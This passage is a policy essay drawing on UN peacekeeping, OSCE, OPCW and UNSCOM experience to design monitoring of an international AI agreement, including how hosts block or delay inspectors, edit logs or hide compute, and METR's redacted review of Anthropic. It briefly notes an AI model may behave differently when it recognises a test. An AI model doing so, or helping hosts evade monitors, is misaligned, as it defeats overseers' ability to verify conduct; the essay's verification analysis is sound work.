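A government that expels monitors does so publicly, and other governments will ask what it wants to hide. Few hosts need to take that risk, because they can let the monitors stay and decide which roads are open to them, which flights may take off and which visas are issued on time. The monitors may then report accurately on every place they can reach but miss the most important one.

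### Bargaining after consent

Rahn's (2025) University of Oxford doctoral thesis, *Access Denied*, gives the most detailed account of how hosts control what peacekeepers see. She distinguishes consent, which a government either gives or withholds for the whole country, from access, which is the peacekeepers' practical ability to move, patrol and observe in a particular place. Access varies from town to town and month to month, and the host keeps bargaining over it for as long as the mission lasts.

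In Rahn's theory, a host government wants some of what a mission brings, such as legitimacy, foreign money and someone to watch the rebels, but it doesn't want witnesses to its own abuses. It can therefore welcome peacekeepers in one district and block them in the next. Sebastián and Gorur treat such obstruction as a sign of weak consent, but Rahn's theory implies that a host may be satisfied with a mission and still block it where doing so serves its interests. Likewise, a state that wanted an AI agreement to survive might still prefer to keep monitors out of one of its data centres.

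The host can influence patrols directly, as when soldiers turn one back, or indirectly, when peacekeepers expect a refusal and send the patrol somewhere easier, which leaves no record of a refusal. A blog post from the Global Development Institute describes this indirect influence in Darfur, the region of western Sudan where the UN and the African Union ran a joint mission from 2008. A former member of the mission's human rights staff said patrols to check reports of abuse had largely stopped for fear of hijackings. He had pictures of a car park full of Land Cruisers that sometimes did not move for weeks.

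In *The Big Lesson of Peacekeeping in Sudan*, Duursma compares the Sudanese government's methods to pinioning, the removal of the end joint of a bird's wing so that it cannot fly. A host can hold up imported supplies, withhold visas, stop patrols at checkpoints, restrict flights or declare senior staff unwelcome.

He also describes how notifying South Sudanese officials of UN flights, at first a courtesy, came to give them a veto. The officials had warned the UN that their forces might shoot at its aircraft by accident if nobody told them about the flights, so the UN began to notify them of every flight. Officials then left notices unanswered, and numerous flights to investigate human rights abuses never took off. An AI monitor would also have to announce its visits to be let in, so its agreement with the host should treat silence as permission.

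### Where the refusals fall

To test her theory, Rahn built a dataset of movement restrictions in 15 UN missions in 12 African countries from 2000 to 2023. She and five researchers read the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council and recorded each restriction by municipality and month. They counted only deliberate acts against the peacekeepers, such as roadblocks and denied flight permissions, and left out restrictions caused by bad weather, general fighting or helicopter shortages. The data cover 196,470 municipality-months, and the UN reported restrictions in 19.8% of them.

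Rahn compared these records with data on attacks against civilians. Three months after government forces attacked civilians in a municipality, the UN reported restrictions there in 38% of cases. After rebel attacks, the figure was 18%, slightly below the average for all municipality-months.

After allowing for population, terrain, travel time and other local conditions, Rahn found that the odds of a restriction (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 2.3 times as high where government forces had attacked civilians. That would raise the chance of a restriction from the average of 19.8% to about 36%. The result held when she compared municipalities only within the same country and year, which removes the influence of national events such as elections. Across these stricter tests, the odds were 2.25 to 2.54 times as high.

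Rebel violence had no such general effect. After accounting for local conditions, it made almost no difference to restrictions, and in comparisons within countries it was associated with fewer of them. However, restrictions became more common after rebel attacks in areas whose ethnic groups were represented in the government. The thesis's estimates of that increase range from 9% to 79% in different places, so only the direction is reasonably clear.

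Restrictions also rose after government forces killed rebels in battle, but not after rebels killed government soldiers. The odds of a restriction grew by 2.4% with each month since a mission's start and by 6.4% with each month closer to its end. If AI hosts behave similarly, a monitor will have its best access early and should use that time to make frequent visits routine.

All of this evidence comes from the UN's own reports, which are political documents. A mission may leave out a host's refusals in order to stay on good terms with it, or stress them after an atrocity to put pressure on the host. Stressing refusals after atrocities could produce part of Rahn's pattern even if the host blocked patrols at the same rate everywhere.

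The records are also coarse. A one-day roadblock counts the same as a month-long one, and when a report gave no dates, the researchers assumed that the restriction lasted for the whole reporting period, which could be six months. Rahn found no rise in restrictions before government attacks, but the data include a refusal only if someone had asked for access. In March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed more than 500 people in the village of Moura, and the government refused the UN access before, during and after the attack.

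Rahn reports associations and does not claim to have proved the cause. Still, danger and bad roads would hinder patrols after rebel attacks as much as after government ones, so they cannot easily explain the gap between 38% and 18%. Her evidence on where missions station their troops is weaker. In twelve missions, peacekeepers were more likely to deploy in areas that supported rebels than in areas aligned with the government, whatever the level of violence against civilians. A host steering the mission would want this, but the UN has its own reasons to go where the state is weak.

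*Here's what can undermine peacekeeping missions* (Duursma, 2018) reports a partly different result from Darfur. Duursma used records that UN field analysts compiled between January 2008 and April 2009. Obstruction and intimidation of peacekeepers were more likely in places with more violence against civilians, even after he controlled for armed clashes, disputed territory and the presence of peacekeepers. In his data, however, both government forces and rebels interfered.

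Duursma's measure of obstruction includes intimidation, which any armed group can carry out, while Rahn counts only blocked movement and covers one region for fifteen months. Both find that obstruction is more common where there is something for monitors to see. Only Rahn's data support the claim that hosts block monitors mainly to hide their own conduct.

Totals are less useful than these patterns because totals depend heavily on who does the counting. Sudan Tribune's *UN accuse Sudan of intimidating Darfur peacekeepers* (2009) cites a UN report that officials had turned back at least 42 patrols since that January. Rahn documents more than 4,000 restrictions in Sudan over the whole period she studied. An AI agreement would have to define a refusal before anyone could count refusals, and the definition should include late visas, equipment stuck in customs and visits the monitor cancelled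 because it expected a refusal.

### Eritrea and South Sudan

Eritrea went furthest in restricting what monitors could see. After it fought a border war with Ethiopia, the UN sent a mission in 2000 to monitor the ceasefire. Ethiopia signed a status-of-forces agreement, but Eritrea never did. Within seven months the mission had recorded 113 restrictions by Eritrea and 30 by Ethiopia. Eritrea set up roadblocks, refused permission for low-altitude flights and prevented the mission from recruiting local staff. It later prohibited night patrols and cut the mission's fuel. According to Rahn, Eritrea was particularly strict in areas where its army was reportedly moving troops, which the mission was there to monitor.

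By early 2006, Eritrea was refusing the UN peacekeeping mission access 10 to 12 times a day, though it had not withdrawn its consent to the mission. In 2008, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon acknowledged that the restrictions had undermined the mission's mandate, and the Security Council closed the mission.

Eritrea had a real grievance, since Ethiopia would not hand over the town of Badme, which an international commission had awarded to Eritrea in 2002. But the restrictions began in 2001, before that ruling. The head of the mission dated them to early 2004 in his final report, a mistake Rahn found by checking the mission's earlier reports. She suggests that systematic records from the start could have prompted diplomacy in time. That may be too hopeful, because the Security Council received the early reports, which counted the restrictions, and did little in response.

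South Sudan is now putting similar pressure on its UN mission. Human Rights Watch's *UN Security Council Should Resist South Sudan Attempt to Undermine Peacekeepers* reports that in November 2025 the government demanded that the UN withdraw 70% of its international peacekeepers, ground its helicopters, and close operating bases and sites that shelter civilians. Meeting any of these demands would reduce what the mission can see. In December the foreign minister repeated the demand to close the bases at Wau and Bentiu, two of the largest outside the capital, citing sovereignty and national security. The government also complained that the UN had not consulted it about plans to shrink the mission, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN cautions South Sudan over Wau, Bentiu base closures*.

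The UN was already closing bases to save money, so it is hard to separate the effects of host pressure from those of budget cuts. *The UN Mission in South Sudan* (2026), a Stimson Center note on a workshop held in May, reports a reduction from 28 bases to 18. An earlier assessment had concluded that the mission needed about 36 to carry out its full mandate. Workshop participants also described blocked movement, taxes on the mission's supplies and local officials who read agreements differently from their superiors in the capital. An AI monitor would face the last of these problems if a ministry approved a visit but the company refused it, citing its own security rules.

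The UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) still faces restrictions. At a meeting in Jonglei state in mid-2026, its staff raised delays in flight clearances and restrictions along patrol routes, according to UNMISS's *Stakeholders renew commitment to humanitarian access and civilian protection*. On 10 November 2026 the head of the mission told the Security Council that access restrictions had risen by 38% over the past year (UNMISS 2026). The context indicates that she meant restrictions on aid delivery, not on the mission's own patrols.

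### An invented example: one guilty site in fifty

An invented example helps show why refusals are so useful to a host. Suppose a state has 50 data centres under an AI agreement and one of them breaks the rules. Each quarter, inspectors pick 10 at random to visit, and they always recognise the violation if they get into the centre where it is happening. These assumptions favour the inspectors.

The guilty site has a 20% chance of a visit in any quarter and an 80% chance of escaping one. The chance that inspectors reach it within a year is therefore:

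1 − 0.8^4 = 59%

If the host can refuse visits whenever it likes, it can admit the inspectors to the 49 innocent sites and find a reason to turn them away from the other one. The chance of detection then falls to zero, but the inspectors can still truthfully report that the host cooperated with about 98% of their 40 visits.

Refusals are weak evidence that a host is hiding something, because honest hosts also refuse visits when there is a fire alarm, a power failure or a guard who never received the letter. If this happens on 2% of visits, an innocent host will refuse about 0.8 visits a year. A guilty host will refuse about 1.6 on average, about 0.8 for the same honest reasons and 0.8 at the site it is hiding.

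A difference of less than one refusal a year is too small to tell the two hosts apart. If the monitor raised an alarm after two refusals in a year, it would catch a guilty host 48% of the time and accuse an innocent one 19% of the time. Waiting for more data would help, but a model trained in the first year would be in use long before the monitor had enough.

### Repeat visits and penalties

The simplest remedy is a prompt second attempt, which peacekeepers have used with some success. Leaders of the UN mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) told field commanders to hold their ground when government troops blocked a patrol. According to Duursma, some platoons slept at checkpoints for up to three days until the soldiers let them through. In 2026, soldiers at a checkpoint turned back part of a convoy bound for the remote town of Chukudum. UNMISS says the peacekeepers drove 20 kilometres back in the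 dark, camped beside the road and eventually got through. Both accounts describe successes, the second comes from the mission itself, and nobody has published how often such persistence fails.

In the example, if inspectors return after two days and only one in ten honest obstacles is still there, an innocent host would refuse them twice in a row about 0.08 times a year, or once in twelve years. A guilty host that kept refusing access would produce two refusals in a row about 0.9 times a year. Two consecutive refusals at one site are therefore strong evidence of guilt, while a single refusal is hardly any.

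A host that has broken the rules does best to use a two-day delay to clean up and then let inspectors in. A patrol that reaches a village three days late can still find burned houses and talk to survivors, but inspectors who reach a data centre two days late may find that the operator has stopped the forbidden run, moved the model abroad and edited the log. A repeat visit works only if something has preserved the evidence in the meantime.

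If the parties instead counted every refusal as a breach, the same 2% rate of honest refusals would put 55% of innocent hosts in breach at least once a year, and governments would soon stop taking breaches seriously. A better rule would require an explanation and a second visit after the first refusal, and presume a breach after the second. The host could still rebut the presumption, but it would have to produce the evidence.

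The record of peace operations gives little reason to think that calling a refusal a "breach" would deter anyone by itself. Blocking a patrol already violates a status-of-forces agreement, and governments have done it thousands of times. Rahn observes that mandates rarely specify what should happen if a host withholds access. Duursma recommends that the UN and the host agree in advance how to handle obstruction, and that the mission object to even small infringements. For AI, Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) proposes graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. A modest automatic penalty would probably deter more refusals than a severe one that governments have to debate first.

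The mission and the army in South Sudan also have a standing body where they try to resolve such problems. It can clear up misunderstandings between headquarters and a checkpoint, and an AI monitor would need something similar for disputes over badges and safety rules. But it hasn't ended the refusals. When the mission's new head chaired her first meeting of this body in mid-2026, denials of access at illegal checkpoints were a key issue, according to UNMISS's *Top UN envoy in South Sudan reaffirms partnership*.

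### Managed access

Hosts that refused inspectors access to a data centre would often cite a respectable reason, the need to protect commercial or military secrets. Managed access makes that excuse much weaker. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover sensitive equipment, put away documents, log off computers and limit access to rooms that the inspectors pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. At a data centre, inspectors might count racks and check the serial numbers of chips they choose, with the screens turned off.

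Limiting how many rooms inspectors may enter lowers the chance of detection. Suppose that the violation in the example is in one of 20 rooms and that the inspectors may pick five. A visit to the right site now finds the violation only a quarter of the time, and the chance of detection within a year falls from 59% to about 19%. Four times as many visits would roughly make up for this, but the host would then have to worry about its secrets four times as often.

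Daley argues that these pressures reinforce each other. A host that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and rivals then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. He therefore wants monitoring that can show whether the host is complying without revealing anything else about the site, and that lets the host check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work for large computing sites against a hostile state.

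Managed access also gives a dishonest host a legal way to steer what inspectors see. The host decides what counts as sensitive, so it can apply that label to the racks inspectors most need to see. The agreement could limit this by fixing in advance what a host may never conceal, such as the number of chips, their serial numbers and the cables that leave the building. The inspectors should choose which rooms to visit only after they arrive.

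### Cameras and seals

Repeat visits need cameras and seals to preserve evidence between them. A broken seal can show that someone opened a cabinet or rerouted a cable, although only network taps and power sensors could indicate what the chips were computing. With these records, a host that had broken the rules would gain much less from delaying inspectors for two days, because the inspectors could see what had happened while they waited outside.

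Remote monitoring also gives a host fewer chances to refuse access, but the host can still cover or remove the equipment, as North Korea and Iran did with the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras. In both cases the agency knew at once that it had lost its view, whereas the peacekeepers outside Moura had no such warning about places they had never tried to visit.

The monitor can reduce accidental interruptions by giving each camera a battery and a spare. If a site then went completely dark, a fault would be a less plausible explanation, and the parties could treat the blackout as they would a refused visit. They would need to distinguish a camera's failure to transmit from a host's failure to let a technician repair it, because every host will have cameras that fail but can control whether the technician gets in.

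None of these devices solves the problem that Dong raises: an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the host is honest and gives the inspectors full access.

### Challenge inspections

Random visits cover only declared sites, and a state that cheats carefully would do its forbidden work elsewhere. Challenge inspections are meant for that case. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of all its members. The host may use managed access but has no right to refuse the inspection.

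The treaty has been in force since 1997 and no state has ever used this right. Supporters can argue that the threat of inspection deters cheating, but sceptics can reply that states are afraid to use it. An accuser may have to reveal how it came to suspect the site, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a challenge in return. Without a case to examine, we can't tell which explanation is correct, or whether a host would let inspectors in.

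Even the number of inspections can be hard to agree on. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate.

An AI agreement could avoid some of the reluctance to request challenges by using an automatic trigger, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, so that no party has to accuse another. A small quota of challenges that each party is expected to use every year would have a similar effect, because each request would be less insulting. It would also show early on whether hosts comply, while little is at stake.

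Speed is the harder problem. The chemical weapons treaty lets a host keep inspectors out of a suspected site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That may be quick enough for a chemical plant, where traces remain on pipes and in soil. But the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could pass the draft agreement's training limit in about three days, so an operator could start a forbidden run when the inspectors landed and finish it before they entered the site. The 24-hour limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be short enough to interrupt such a run, but the 24 hours begin only after the United States and China have both approved the inspection.

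## Whether monitors report what they find

An inspector who reaches the right site in time still needs the monitor's headquarters to report the finding. Officials there also negotiate with the host over visas, supplies and the next visit, and they know the host could withhold all of these after a critical report. They may tone a finding down before any government asks them to.

### Darfur

By early 2011, most UN agencies in Darfur were declining to discuss government interference for fear of being expelled, according to *UN Accused of Caving In to Khartoum Over Darfur*, an article from around that time by the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR). Sudan had already expelled 13 aid agencies after the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for its president. Ibrahim Gambari, who led the joint peacekeeping mission in Darfur, told IWPR that his mission would say whatever the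 agencies were afraid to say.

His mission did not always do so. Aicha Elbasri became its spokeswoman in August 2012 and resigned the following April because she believed it was hiding attacks by government forces and their militias from the public. By her account, a senior officer told her that peacekeepers sometimes had to behave like diplomats and could not say everything they saw. She gave a large set of internal documents to the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which based a series of articles on them in April 2014.

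Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon ordered a review, and his office announced the results on 29 October 2014. The reviewers examined 16 incidents and found that the mission had not sent headquarters full reports on five of them. All five involved possible wrongdoing by government or pro-government forces. The reviewers found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but they did find a tendency to under-report unless the mission was absolutely certain of the facts. Elbasri rejected the conclusion about a cover-up and wanted an inquiry from outside the UN. The 16 incidents came from her allegations, so five out of 16 is not an estimate of how often the mission under-reported.

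A monitor that waits for certainty before reporting can withhold most of what it knows. Suppose it has evidence of 20 violations and is 80% sure of each. About 16 of them probably happened, but it will report none. If it instead reported all 20 as "probable", it would be right about 16.

Ban said such silence could not be condoned. He promised that sensitive information would reach headquarters and the Security Council promptly, and that the mission would be more open with the media. These promises were tested on the evening after the announcement, when Sudanese soldiers entered the town of Tabit. Reports of mass rape soon followed. The mission got into Tabit on 9 November, but Sudanese soldiers and police were present. The next day it announced that none of the residents it interviewed had confirmed the reports. The UN later acknowledged that the military presence had made a conclusive investigation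 difficult. Human Rights Watch never got into Tabit, but it interviewed witnesses by telephone and reported in February 2015 that soldiers had raped at least 221 women and girls.

The mission's first statement was literally accurate, but it left out the fact readers most needed to judge it. When the UN asked to go back, Sudan refused, told the mission to close its human rights office in Khartoum, and demanded a plan for its departure.

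In the invented state, one of the 50 data centres is in breach. With ten random visits a quarter, inspectors have a 59% chance of reaching it within a year. If the host responds to a critical report by halving the visits, that falls to 34%. A head of mission could reasonably conclude that reporting one finding is not worth that loss. But the same reasoning will apply to the next finding, so a monitor that always follows it will keep its access and never report anything serious.

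### Why reporting continued in South Sudan

South Sudan's government obstructed the UN mission there as persistently as Sudan's did, yet the mission kept publishing. In *The Impact of Host-State Consent on the Protection of Civilians*, Duursma, Lindberg Bromley and Gorur (2024) compared it with the mission in the Central African Republic, where the host was far more cooperative until 2020. In South Sudan, poor consent ended the mission's support for state institutions and kept patrols out of many of the places that needed them most. The researchers had expected it to cripple all of a mission's work to protect civilians, but human rights reporting continued even though officials detained and expelled UN staff. In May 2014, five months into the civil war, the mission published a report on grave abuses by both sides, and from 2018 it reported more openly.

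Duursma and colleagues do not fully explain the difference, but their account suggests some reasons. In May 2014 the Security Council stopped the mission's work with the state and made human rights monitoring one of its main tasks. The mission then had fewer joint projects to protect, and staying silent would have meant failing to do its job. At the peak, it was also sheltering more than 200,000 displaced people at its bases. Many had presumably seen the violence, and investigators could talk to them without passing a checkpoint. Human Rights Watch also avoided checkpoints when it telephoned witnesses in Tabit.

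Human rights staff in UN missions report to the High Commissioner for Human Rights in Geneva as well as to their head of mission. This lets them bypass a cautious head of mission, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A Human Rights Watch researcher complained to IWPR that the staff in Darfur, who could also report to Geneva, were not doing so.

The comparison covers only two missions. It shows that reporting continued but not that it was complete, since nobody outside the mission knows what its staff left out. For an AI monitor, the closest equivalents to the people sheltering at the bases would be whistleblowers, power records and chip sales data, all sources it can use without a site visit.

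### Daily reports from Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, gave its monitors in eastern Ukraine little discretion over what to report. The unarmed monitors watched the conflict there from 2014 to 2022 and published a report almost every day in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Each report gave the number of explosions and listed heavy weapons that were closer to the front than the parties had agreed. It also listed every refusal of access, usually with the place, the side that had stopped the patrol and the reason the guards gave.

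The mission reported every refusal, so nobody at headquarters had to decide whether a particular one was worth disputing, and an armed group could hardly treat a routine entry as a hostile act. Over time the lists showed that most refusals happened in areas held by Russian-backed forces. The mission also published findings that could embarrass a powerful state. In August 2018 it reported that its drone had observed trucks crossing the Russian border at night where there was no border post.

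Although the mission published these refusals to let monitors pass, they continued until it closed, because being listed carried no penalty. The mission also did not say who had broken the ceasefire. It might report that a shell had come from the south-west and leave readers to work out whose guns were there. This probably helped it keep working on both sides of the front for eight years. But it also let a government quote a total, such as the more than 400,000 ceasefire violations it recorded in 2017, without admitting to any of them.

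An AI monitor could publish its routine data in this way. A daily list might include late visas, refused visits and broken sensors, with each site identified only by a code so that attackers could not learn which building had lost its cameras. The monitor would still need a procedure for declaring that a party had broken the agreement.

### Separate laboratories and separate verdicts

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, divides the work so that no single office controls a finding. When its inspectors collect a sample for outside analysis, they split and seal it, and the organisation sends the parts to at least two laboratories from an approved list. It adds control samples so that the chemists can't tell which samples came from the site. If each laboratory had a 5% chance of a wrong result and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 of 400 cases, on average.

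The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) separates what happened from who did it. In Syria, its Fact-Finding Mission could conclude only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A joint investigation with the UN named culprits from 2016 until a Russian veto ended it in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and it created a separate team to do so.

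The attack on Douma, near Damascus, tested both arrangements. On 7 April 2018, 43 people died there during a government offensive. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked, in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, argued that someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. That would have pointed to the rebels. WikiLeaks then published an email in which another inspector complained that a draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria cited the leaks as proof that the OPCW had given in to Western pressure.

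The OPCW replied in February 2020 with the results of an inquiry into the leaks. According to the inquiry, Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission, and the other inspector had left before most of the analysis was done. Director-General Fernando Arias stood by the report. In January 2023 the attribution team published its own findings, based on 70 samples, 66 witness statements and new work by outside specialists on how the cylinders had fallen. The team considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

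The evidence now strongly favours the OPCW's conclusion. But the OPCW's first formal response to the inspectors dealt with their breach of confidentiality, and it took almost three more years to publish a detailed rebuttal. Split samples could not have prevented the dispute, because the inspectors disagreed mainly about how to interpret the results. Publishing their dissent with a reply beside it would have left much less to leak. Most people wanted to know who was responsible for the Douma attack, but the separation of tasks delayed that finding, and the OPCW named a culprit only after nearly five years. An AI monitor would need to identify who was responsible within days or weeks.

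### METR and Anthropic

Outside assessors of AI companies already face a choice between access and candour. The fullest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

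Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's attempt to measure how much faster AI was improving at Anthropic and how much of the increase came from AI itself. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked with the company for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

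Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the text. METR had the right to disclose that the company had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR did both, writing that it could freely share its main conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. It added a table of what it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

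Outsiders can therefore check only part of the argument. METR published an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgment in settling on "about twice". Unlike the OSCE in Ukraine, which published its observations but withheld its verdict, METR could not publish most of the observations behind its verdict.

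METR reports that Anthropic explained the redactions by saying the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. The company had warned in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, and said that evaluators would see it on the public's behalf. Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full text, and the company refused. Replying for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026) wrote the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the reasons against publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from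 a committee.

The company's reason has some force, because details of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do the same and worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same reason could justify withholding anything a company might find embarrassing about its pace, and Anthropic alone decided where to apply it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what confidential access can reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of that report, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

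Some weeks before METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should be able to judge an evaluator's evidence for themselves. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argued that if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but wants Congress to demand the full version.

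METR has been unusually frank about its restraint in reporting on AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None could veto the report, but each could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR says it needed good relations with the companies and so contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. This resembles what the UN's reviewers found in Darfur, except that METR disclosed its restraint voluntarily, rather than after a leak.

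METR has also published criticism, and it has not always lost access as a result. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, the company gave METR deeper access than before. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was then under public pressure to accept outside scrutiny and was preparing to sell shares. A company under less pressure might have reacted differently.

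Access remains voluntary, and its terms can change between projects. During the same eleven weeks, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. For a shorter evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

### Rules for publication

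An AI monitor would need to settle these terms in the founding agreement, before it had a finding that anyone wanted to soften. Suppose its inspectors conclude that a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The case could proceed as follows:

1. Within a day, the monitor tells every party that a site has probably exceeded the limit and how confident it is. Neither the host nor the monitor's own leadership can delay this notice.
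2. The company has ten days to mark passages it wants removed. It must give a reason for each from a short list, such as training methods, customer data or security weaknesses. Embarrassment and commercial reputation are not on the list.
3. A reviewer who has read all the evidence, and who has no part in negotiating access, rules on each request within five days. Where a detail has to go, the reviewer replaces it with a vaguer one. The report might say "between two and five times the limit" and omit the number of chips and the running time.
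4. The company and its government write replies, which the monitor prints unedited beside the finding. They can point out errors, and the monitor publishes a list of the corrections it makes. They cannot rewrite the text.
5. The report appears on the twentieth day even if a reply is late. It includes any inspector's dissent and states which conclusions rest on redacted evidence.

No host should be able to remove a finding, the number of refused visits or the fact that an assessment began. Keeping the start of an assessment on record would prevent hosts from withdrawing silently, as METR allowed in its pilot. Inspectors should also report weaker findings, with a stated level of confidence, so that they don't face the Darfur mission's choice between certainty and silence.

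Someone outside the original team should also see the full evidence. The OPCW can send half a sample to another laboratory, and an AI monitor could give the same records to a second group of analysts and publish both results. Choosing that group would be difficult under a treaty between the United States and China, because the rival most eager to check the evidence would also be the most likely to exploit it. A British committee reading Anthropic's secrets would pose less of a risk. The second group could come from countries without leading AI companies and work in a closed room at the monitor's headquarters, provided those countries have people with the necessary skills.

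These rules would make it harder to soften a report, but they would not protect the monitor from retaliation. With a fixed timetable, the monitor's head could at least truthfully tell an angry minister that nobody at the organization can hold the report back.

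## Staff, secrets and national intelligence

Publication rules do little good if the host country can say that the inspectors work for a rival government. That suspicion is hard to avoid because the people who know how to find a hidden weapons programme mostly come from the few countries that have built one, and those countries' intelligence services often know best where to look. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors relied on a few governments for staff and information, and the United States used the inspections as cover for spying.

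### The Special Commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It left the nuclear part to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the rest. Most people expected the job to take about a year, so UNSCOM had no regular budget. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM, governments lent the commission almost all its staff and paid their salaries. The United States also supplied a U-2 surveillance plane for free, painted in UN colours. Many countries sent their best experts, and the first team was in Iraq within two months.

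UNSCOM needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding parts of its weapons programmes. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, the year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan. Papers that emerged after he left showed that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, and in 1999 UNSCOM still did not accept Iraq's account as complete. Despite the obstruction, by 1999 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and overseen or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999).

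Information also flowed back to the governments that helped. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, gave evidence to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official investigation of the later war. He said UNSCOM's teams were briefed and debriefed at an American base in Bahrain. Some inspectors came from intelligence services and, in his words, "performed a sort of dual function".

Reports of eavesdropping through UNSCOM appeared in January 1999. In one operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about, inspectors carried commercial scanners to pick up the radio traffic of the Iraqis who were hiding weapons from them. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings.

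*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) revealed the other operation in March 1999. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending their pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence agents, and they hid antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. US officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms inspections and decided to take it. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy head about the operation but did not tell its leaders, Rolf Ekeus and his successor Richard Butler.

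Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but said all of it was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

The inspectors had already left Iraq when the spying was disclosed. They withdrew on 16 December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and Iraq refused to let them back. The disclosures made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should return, because Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years and could now cite American newspaper reports in support. The Council replaced UNSCOM a year later.

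### The Kosovo Verification Mission

The OSCE's mission in Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia, drew a similar charge. The mission began deploying unarmed monitors in November 1998 to check a ceasefire between government forces and ethnic Albanian guerrillas. It left in March 1999, four days before NATO started bombing Yugoslavia.

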